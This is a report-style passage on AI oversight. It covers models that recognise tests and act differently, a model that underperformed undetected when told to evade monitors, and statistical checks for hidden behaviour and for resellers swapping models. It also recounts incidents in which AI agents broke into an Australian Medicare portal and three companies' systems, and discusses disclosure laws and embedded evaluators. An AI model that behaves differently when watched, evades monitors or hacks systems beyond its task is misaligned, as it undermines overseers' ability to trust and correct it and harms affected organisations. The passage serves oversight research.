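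Later system cards from 2026 report the same problem. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness, which was "not always verbalized", and that Claude Sonnet 5 spoke of being tested significantly more often than earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment results can establish. It also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in tests without the monitors noticing. OpenAI was deliberately trying to make the model misbehave in these tests. Overall, it found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety rules.

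Internal measurements of whether a model has recognised a test are hard to check, because nobody knows for certain when it has. To create a case in which they did know, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to add a small mark to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. They tried three families of methods for reading a network's internal activity, including ten different probes. None reliably predicted the mark, although the model was responding to conspicuous cues such as exam-style questions.

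Heidari and colleagues found a similar mismatch in six open models. At the best layer of each model, a probe could tell test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7 on Li and colleagues' scale. But the prompts that the probe scored as most test-like were mostly not the ones on which the model mentioned a test. The correlation between the two measures was always below 0.19, and at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested. An examiner who used both measures could get conflicting results for the same prompt and have no way to tell which was right.

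#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test matters only if the model then acts differently, and the evidence on this is mixed. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals it associated with evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and repeated some of its tests. The model became modestly more willing to go along with harmful instructions and misuse, with limited effects elsewhere, according to the system card, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic took this as some evidence that the model might assist misuse more often in real use than in tests. It also suggested an innocent explanation, that the model detects misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested, so suppressing those signals would also make it worse at detecting real misuse.

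Donnelly and colleagues cite research in which adding or removing statements about being tested had at most small effects on open models' answers. They also cite work in which models that mentioned tests tended to behave more safely. The size of the effect therefore seems to depend on the model and the kind of test, so an examiner can't apply a standard correction to the results.

### Comparison with a defeat device

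A model that behaves better when it recognises a test has the same effect as a defeat device, because the official result makes the product look better than it is. The cause can be different, though. Heidari and colleagues examined Olmo, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, at several stages of training. The model already distinguished internally between tests and ordinary conversations after its initial training on large amounts of text, before the developers had taught it to act as an assistant. The distinction became clearer in the next stage and then changed little. Internet text contains many exams and puzzles, so a model might learn what a test looks like from that text alone.

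Volkswagen's software followed a rule that gave the same result every time, while a model may recognise a test on one attempt and miss it on the next, which makes its behaviour harder to reproduce in court. Testers could defeat Volkswagen's software with an unfamiliar driving schedule, but changing the questions is not enough with a model, which may recognise a test it has never seen because the request sounds artificial.

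An AI developer could not declare every way its model responds to different conditions, as a carmaker must for its cars, because it does not know all the conditions that affect the model's behaviour, but it can report what it has measured. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish findings about evaluation awareness that make their own safety results look less reliable, which is the opposite of what Volkswagen did. A developer would be acting much more like Volkswagen if it trained its model to stop showing signs that it recognises tests so that examiners would accept the results.

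### How many sessions a paired comparison needs

An examiner can try to get round evaluation awareness by comparing how a model behaves in obvious tests and in sessions that look like ordinary use. Suppose that a model deletes files without permission in 2 per cent of ordinary sessions and never does so when it recognises a test. As in the calculation about insiders keeping a secret, the chance that *n* ordinary sessions all show nothing is 0.98 to the power of *n*. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, this has to fall to 0.05:

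0.98ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148

The examiner therefore needs about 150 ordinary sessions. A shortcut for estimating this is to divide three by the rate (3 ÷ 0.02 = 150).

Seeing the behaviour once shows that it exists, but not that the model behaves differently in tests. Suppose the examiner runs 150 ordinary sessions and 150 tests, and sees three deletions, all in ordinary sessions. If the rate were the same in both, all three would still fall in ordinary sessions about one time in eight. Five deletions would all fall there only about one time in 32. If deletions occur in 2 per cent of ordinary sessions, as three in 150 suggests, the examiner needs about 460 ordinary sessions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least five, and the same number of tests for comparison.

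The calculation assumes that the model does not detect the examiner in the ordinary sessions. Any session in which it does becomes another test and will not reveal the hidden behaviour. The table gives the number of sessions needed for the same 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

| Share of "ordinary" sessions in which the model recognises the examiner | Rate at which the examiner can see the behaviour | Sessions needed |
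|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 149 |
| Half | 1% | 299 |
| 90% | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| All | 0% | No number is enough |

An examiner who sees no hidden behaviour in 150 sessions therefore cannot tell a safe model from one that has recognised every session as a test. Running more sessions helps only if the model fails to recognise some of them. The university team that tested Volkswagen's cars did not have this problem, because the equipment in the back of the car gave the software no sign that anyone was taking measurements.

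The sessions also have to cover the same variety of work as real use. If the 2 per cent comes entirely from one kind of work, such as moving a company's old records, 150 sessions of other work will not reveal it, however realistic they are. Usually only the developer has a full record of how people use its model. OpenAI researchers have proposed taking real conversations, removing the model's last reply and having the new model write it instead. Li and colleagues tested this approach on several models and found that replacing as many as nine messages did not remove the influence of the model that wrote the original conversation.

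OpenAI's system card for Astra describes a much larger exercise of this type, which simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its programming tool. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model. By the shortcut above, that many tasks would probably reveal a behaviour that occurred once in 18,000 tasks, if the monitors flagged it and the model did not recognise the simulation. But OpenAI chose the tasks, ran them and counted the flags, so outsiders have to trust its result.

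### Checking which model a service runs

An examiner may also want to know whether customers are getting the model that the company declared. Companies that resell access to AI models have a motive to cheat, since they can charge for an expensive model and answer some requests with a cheaper one. Most research on detecting such substitution aims to protect customers, but a regulator would face the same problem if a developer submitted one model for examination and served another.

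*Model Equality Testing* (2024) used a standard statistical method, the two-sample test, to check whether a service was running the same model as a trusted copy. The examiner sends the same prompts to the service and the trusted copy, and collects many answers from each. A computer measures how much the two sets of answers differ, character by character or in slightly larger pieces, and works out how large a difference chance would produce if both sets came from the same model. A larger difference is evidence that the service is running something else.

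Zhu and colleagues proposed a test in 2025 that needs only one answer from the service for each prompt. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the examiner has a trusted copy of the model write about 100 answers to the same prompt, then ranks the service's answer among them by the probability the trusted copy assigns to each. If the service runs the model it claims to, its answers should be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If they cluster at one end, that suggests the service is running a different model.

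*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the first kind of test to "shadow" services, unofficial resellers of well-known models. It compared their answers with those of the official services on sets of mathematics, science and safety questions. One reseller's versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed significantly from the official models on the mathematics and science questions, and a separate identification method supported this finding. At the threshold used, an honest service would fail about one test in 20, so agreement between methods and question sets is stronger evidence than any single failure.

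#### Partial substitution

A reseller that replaces only some of a model's answers is harder to catch. Honest companies also change a model's answers when they adjust its randomness settings, discourage repetition or add their own instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that tries to distinguish these changes from substitution.

The examiner collects one answer to each of 200 prompts and uses its own copy of the claimed model to calculate how surprising each answer is. The surprise of each word or part of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The test subtracts the average surprise implied by the model's probabilities, adds up the differences across the answer, and divides the total by its standard deviation. An answer that the claimed model wrote should score near zero, and in theory would score above three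 only about once in 700 answers.

When an honest service changes its settings, all the scores tend to shift together, so the test adjusts the assumed randomness setting until the scores centre on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above three. It raises an alarm if the count is higher than the company found when it simulated honest services with a range of settings.

On 26 services that appeared to be honest, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. The company then simulated services that answered 10 per cent of requests with another model. With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, the test caught at least 69 per cent of them in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. It worked best when the substitute came from a different family of models.

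The test did badly when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, taken from the developer's own platform and run with ordinary user settings. It never caught a 10 per cent substitution, even with 400 requests, and it caught a 25 per cent substitution in 7 per cent of cases. The same older release from another provider was much easier to detect, so the result depends on how a provider runs the substitute as well as on which model it is. The paper also reports that the two earlier tests detected nothing under comparable conditions, but the company behind it adapted those tests itself and has an interest in the comparison.

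*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test that also tries to identify the substitute model and estimate how many requests it answers. This could give a regulator more evidence than an anomaly alone, although the company could still blame a statistical match with a cheaper model on a configuration error.

These tests need something to compare the service with. API-TAIL requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on models whose developers publish them. For other models, an examiner can compare a reseller with the official service but has nothing independent to compare the official service with. A regulator could fix this by requiring the developer to deposit a copy of the model the regulator examined. The test would then show whether customers were getting that model, but it would not cover models that the company uses only internally.

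A provider could also defeat the comparison by recognising the examiner, as Uber did. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses attacks including "benchmark evasion", in which a provider would answer familiar test questions with the genuine model and other requests with a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that passing its test does not certify honest service, because the test covers only the sampled questions. An examiner can make evasion harder by using ordinary customer accounts, varying the times and locations of requests, and sending prompts that look like real use. API-TAIL drew many of its prompts from real conversations, but 200 unrelated questions arriving from a new account within an hour could still look like an inspection.

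## AI systems and incidents that developers did not disclose

In the auditing experiments, the examiners already had the model. An overseer who does not know that a model exists, or that it has broken into somebody's computer, cannot investigate. Outsiders have learned of undisclosed AI systems from public records, puzzled users and company insiders. The developers themselves revealed the two incidents described below, one of them only after a newspaper asked. Little of this was concealment as this report uses the term, because hardly any regulator had a clear right to the information at the time.

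### Clearview AI and the police files

Clearview AI, an American company, sells police an app that tries to identify a person from a photograph. The app compares the photograph with images that Clearview copied from public websites, and by 2019 the company had copied about 3 billion images. According to the New Statesman, Clearview sold the service to hundreds of police departments while trying to keep its own existence secret.

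Clearview was hard to keep secret because it had many police customers, and American police have to release many of their records to anyone who asks. MuckRock, a website that helps people request government records, was working with the non-profit Open the Government to ask large police departments for contracts, emails, policies and invoices about facial recognition. Atlanta was the first city to release papers about Clearview, including a legal memo. Kashmir Hill, a *New York Times* reporter, recalled in a talk at the University of Virginia School of Law that the memo was headed "privileged and confidential". Freddy Martinez of Open the Government had passed it to her in November 2019, and her newspaper published the story in January 2020.

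An Atlanta record from August 2019 gives an estimate of 200 agencies using Clearview's app, while the company told the newspaper that it had more than 600 police customers. Officers also ran searches on behalf of colleagues elsewhere, so a list of contracts would have left out some users. Emails from Clifton, New Jersey, show that officers there liked being able to look people up in the field without telling them.

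Marketplace (2023) quotes Hill as writing that no overarching law gives Americans control over the photos that others take of them. American regulators therefore had no general right to be told about Clearview's database, and in the United States the company's secrecy was closer to a trade secret than to Uber's Greyball. Clearview has run afoul of privacy rules in other countries, but none of these accounts describes it giving a regulator a false answer. Publicity did not stop Clearview, and by 2023 its database held 30 billion images.

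### Microsoft's chatbot test in India

In November 2022 a user in India posted some odd replies from Sydney, a chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing, on the company's support forum. Fortune (2023) drew attention to users in India three months later, after the *New York Times* had published a conversation in which Sydney told a columnist that it was in love with him. The forum posts were public, but readers could not tell from them which model was behind the chatbot or who had approved it.

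In a June 2024 *New York Times* article carried by the NZ Herald, Daniel Kokotajlo said that some OpenAI employees believed Microsoft had quietly tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India. Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI and had recently resigned. Colleagues had told him that Microsoft ran the test without approval from the "deployment safety board", a joint body of the two companies that reviewed new models before release. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the model more widely.

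Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, and Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied it, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the *New Yorker* published its own investigation, Microsoft confirmed that the tests had used GPT-4, according to a summary by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. OpenAI had advised against the tests, according to the same summary. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board, heard about them informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned them.

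Skipping the review in 2022 broke only a private arrangement, because the AI laws described below did not yet exist and no regulator expected a report. In its response to a British government request for safety policies, Microsoft (2023) wrote that the two companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021, "well ahead of regulation". The denial matters more to an overseer. Shaw may have had bad information, but an official who had asked the same question in 2024 and relied on his answer would have dropped the matter.

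### An OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a government website. The agent, a model that can act on the web by itself, lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, read parts of internal files, and created a small test file.

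This account and the dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November at a senator's request.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally, after a review of past agent runs |
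| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, notice the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, rate its impact as "low" and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | The government makes it public |

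OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to apologise to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, but had since learned that it was better to inform them even with partial information. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

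Services Australia had some of the evidence in its own logs before the email arrived. Its staff then searched the logs to check that the agent had done only what OpenAI described. Like the tobacco invoices in the customs archive, the logs were of little use until somebody knew what to look for. Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the intrusion.

OpenAI probably had no duty to report the breach to anyone. Australia had no general requirement to report AI incidents, though it is now considering one, which OpenAI says it would welcome. According to a briefing for the responsible minister, the breach had no regulatory implications, but the government is also considering whether the intrusion itself broke the law. OpenAI reported the breach late but unprompted, so this was not concealment. The agency, like OpenAI, was worried about publicity. On 18 September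 its chief information security officer planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

Even a developer that wants to report everything may not know what its agents have done. OpenAI looked for old incidents only after the discovery that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. It was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search, using its own models to go through around 50 petabytes of data. The review went back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). If an inspector had asked OpenAI in July for a full list of such incidents, the company would probably have given an honest answer that left out the Medicare portal.

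### The Gemini intrusions

*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May 2026 during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models. Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company, but that company had the same name as a real one, and Irregular had accidentally left the test connected to the internet. Gemini got into one company's system by guessing passwords and into the other two with login details it found in a public repository. Google says the model stopped once it identified the companies as real.

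Irregular told the AI companies about the problem in late July. Google then informed the three victims and federal authorities but decided not to make a public statement, because Gemini had done no damage. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for security flaws and report them to the owner, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. That comparison favors Google, because companies that run bug bounties invite the researchers in. Google confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar accidents in tests by Irregular.

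Google kept the matter from the public, but its spokesperson told reporters that the company had notified authorities, as Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* also reports. On the available evidence, this was not concealment. The reports don't name the authority or give the date of the notification, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google acted faster than OpenAI.

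Google could not have reported the Gemini intrusions for about two months, because Irregular ran the test and Google did not yet know about them. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, also attributes the breach to the testing partner's misconfiguration. A law requiring developers to report incidents within a set number of days of discovering them would have given Google no reason to discover this one sooner. Requiring the testing firm to report incidents might have done more, since it had the logs and worked for several developers.

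### Must a developer declare an internal model?

A model that OpenAI was using internally carried out the Medicare breach. As of late 2026, few rules require developers to declare such models, so an overseer might not have known that this one existed.

| Rule | Position in late 2026 | Must a developer declare a model that it uses only internally? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office can enforce its rules for general-purpose models since August | Generally not, if the use is purely internal |
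| California's SB 53 | In force since January | No list of models, but large developers must report on the risks of internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Not yet; its duties will reach "extensive" internal use |
| Illinois's audit requirement | Audits start in 2028 | No audit can reveal one before then |
| White House accord | Voluntary since September | No |
| Whistleblower protections | In force in California and the EU | No, but they protect some employees who report a danger or a breach |

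#### The European Union

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine a model through its interface or source code, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are strong when the Office already knows which model it wants to examine.

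A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks if a model meets the threshold for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer may know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold, so the Commission can hear about it well before customers do. However, the Act's duties apply to models that a provider places on the EU market. Its preamble excludes a model that its developer uses for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

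Much depends on the word "essential". A model that only runs experiments for the research team probably falls outside the Act, whatever its size. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that writes most of the code for a product sold in Europe. The developer is the first to judge whether the Act applies to its model, and if it decides that the Act does not, it has no reason to tell the AI Office that the question came up.

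#### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring a declaration. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, these developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that a single incident involving one of several dangers, such as a model evading its developer's control, causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

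An official who reads the summaries may learn that an undisclosed model exists. But the duty covers only assessments, so a developer that never assessed a model would have nothing to summarise. The developer must also publish a framework explaining how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company. The law does not define "extensively", so if OpenAI had run a new model on a few research projects for a month, its lawyers could reasonably have argued that this did or did not count.

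The law does make lying riskier, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation. That risk matters most where the state can check the summary. Outsiders will be little help with checking, because the law exempts the summaries from public-records requests, which Martinez used to find Clearview.

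SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The definition covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. The Medicare breach injured nobody and, as far as is known, would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar plan and leaves the same word undefined. Developers must register with the state, which will give officials a list of companies to question. Registration would not have exposed any of the systems described here, because every company except Clearview was already widely known by the time the question mattered, and the law is not aimed at companies like Clearview.

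Illinois will require audits from 2028. An audit could find an undeclared model if it covers internal use and lets the auditor ask for records that the developer did not choose. Otherwise the auditor will see only what the developer chooses to show, as when Theranos showed a state inspector only its upstairs laboratory.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed an accord that commits them to working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, so a company that hid a model from its evaluator would break a promise but no law. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns.

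### Protection for people who speak up

Since none of these laws plainly requires a list of internal models, regulators may have to rely on employees to tell them about one. Under SB 53, large developers may not punish employees who work on critical-incident risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. The developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. In the EU, general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August.

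These protections may be least useful for an undeclared internal model. If the developer had no duty to declare the model, an employee who reveals it is not reporting a breach, and the Californian law protects them only if they reasonably believe that the model poses a specific and substantial danger. Kokotajlo and other current and former staff of AI companies complained of this gap in an open letter in 2024. Their lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, pointed out that traditional protections cover reports of illegal activity, whereas employees of AI companies may need to discuss risks that are lawful.

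Kokotajlo had also refused to sign OpenAI's usual exit papers, under which departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company. He was prepared to give up about $1.7 million. OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's shares and would drop the clause.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for such messages, according to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working closely with independent safety organisations.

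Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may lawfully dismiss someone for leaking secrets, and the two men's accounts of their dismissals are not neutral. Still, staff who believe that talking to an evaluator can get them fired will say less to evaluators, whatever the real reason for the dismissals was. OpenAI dismissed the two men just as it was negotiating to let more evaluators in.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic

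On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. METR had already used unpublished documents, written answers and interviews with staff for its 2025 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies were thus declaring internal models voluntarily, and on a larger scale than any law required. But METR relied on each company to identify its most capable model, and the companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

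The new arrangement is meant to give outsiders a continuing view. The first partner Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, would do the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The trial in Gujarat, where auditors reported far more honestly once the plants no longer chose and paid them, suggests the evaluators' concern is reasonable.

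As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what non-profit evaluators published, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports.

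On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture (the design of the network). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

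Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is at the highest of three levels that Anthropic has planned. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest, where an evaluator investigates a narrow subject and needs approval to publish. SecureBio's subject is the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports. This work is useful, but it gives SecureBio no reason to look for other models.

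Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all safety-relevant information, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets such as computing and training details. Outsiders with access to this material can publish their conclusions instead. The first result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November and examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did so to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers.

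METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so a reader of that assessment can tell that evidence is missing and roughly what kind. This is a real improvement on omitting evidence without telling the reader. But the reader has to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### OpenAI's narrower agreements

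OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length. Apollo Research is placing six people in the company for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

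Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, welcomed the agreements but argued they fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI gives assessors access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR sets its own priorities, but only within the selected run. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work.

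Apollo has agreed to an unusual restriction under which it can publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. For example, if an engineer told an Apollo researcher about a model missing from the list OpenAI supplied, Apollo could not publish the remark without attestation or independent evidence, but it could look for other evidence of the model. If OpenAI refused to attest, the public would learn from Apollo's report of the refusal that something was in dispute.

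### Could an embedded evaluator find an undeclared project?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the general case for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Outside evaluators used to test a nearly finished model shortly before its release. But some of the worst dangers could come earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and many depend on facts that testing the model cannot reveal, such as whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

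An evaluator who works in the developer's office and has a company account may also come across things that nobody meant to show them, such as a project that staff mention at lunch or an unfamiliar model name in a log. To hide a project from even six outsiders, a developer would have to keep it out of every shared system they can open and tell its own staff what not to discuss. More people would then know that the company was hiding something and could report it.

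The company's computing budget may be the best place to look for undisclosed AI systems, if the evaluator can see it. Training a large model takes thousands of chips for weeks. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and its declared projects account for 85,000. Repairs, idle time and small experiments will explain part of the remaining 15,000, and the evaluator can ask about the rest. This would work for a large training run but not for a project small enough to pass as idle time or repairs. Using a finished model for internal work takes fewer chips than training it, so an undeclared use of a declared model might never stand out.

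The questions an evaluator has agreed to answer also matter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute developers' safety claims. This could confine them to the models a developer has chosen to make claims about, but a broad enough claim has the opposite effect. One claim Apollo is to assess at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Nobody can check that without a complete list of the models in internal use, so Apollo has good reason to ask how OpenAI compiled its list and whether anything is missing.

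An evaluator with an employee's access can find only what that employee could find. METR's access to Anthropic is modelled on that of the risk assessment teams. If a company kept a project from its own risk teams, an evaluator with the same permissions would miss it too, whereas staff in Theranos's ordinary laboratory could at least see that there was a door they were not supposed to use. An evaluator also learns very little from finding a locked folder, because large companies routinely restrict sensitive projects to the people working on them. AI developers have honest reasons to do this, since a rival or a foreign government might steal a new model.

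The companies' security measures would weaken the evaluators further. Reuters reported that one proposal was to have company employees observe the embedded teams. That might well prevent leaks, but an engineer is unlikely to disclose something awkward in front of a colleague. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would partly solve the problem. The companies also discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once, which would prevent them from noticing when something normal at one company is missing at another. Keeping the architecture secret could make it harder to tell whether an unfamiliar name refers to a new model or a variant of a known one, though it would not necessarily hide a model's existence.

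The small number of reviewers is another limit. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. The six METR staff also have to write their own assessments, so they have little time to look around. Krell does not mention that bank examiners work for the government and that a bank cannot ask them to leave.

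An evaluator who found an undeclared project would still have to report it. Anthropic cannot veto a finding about risks or practices, but a company would probably want to redact the existence of a secret model as commercial information. METR could then dispute the redaction in public without revealing what had been redacted. A regulator that saw the dispute could ask the company directly, but in most places no law would entitle it to an answer. California law might, if the model posed a catastrophic risk.

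METR published its November assessment three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access. The assessment covered the pace of research and did not search for undeclared models, so the fact that it reported none is not evidence that Anthropic has none. Apollo has yet to publish its first reports from inside OpenAI.
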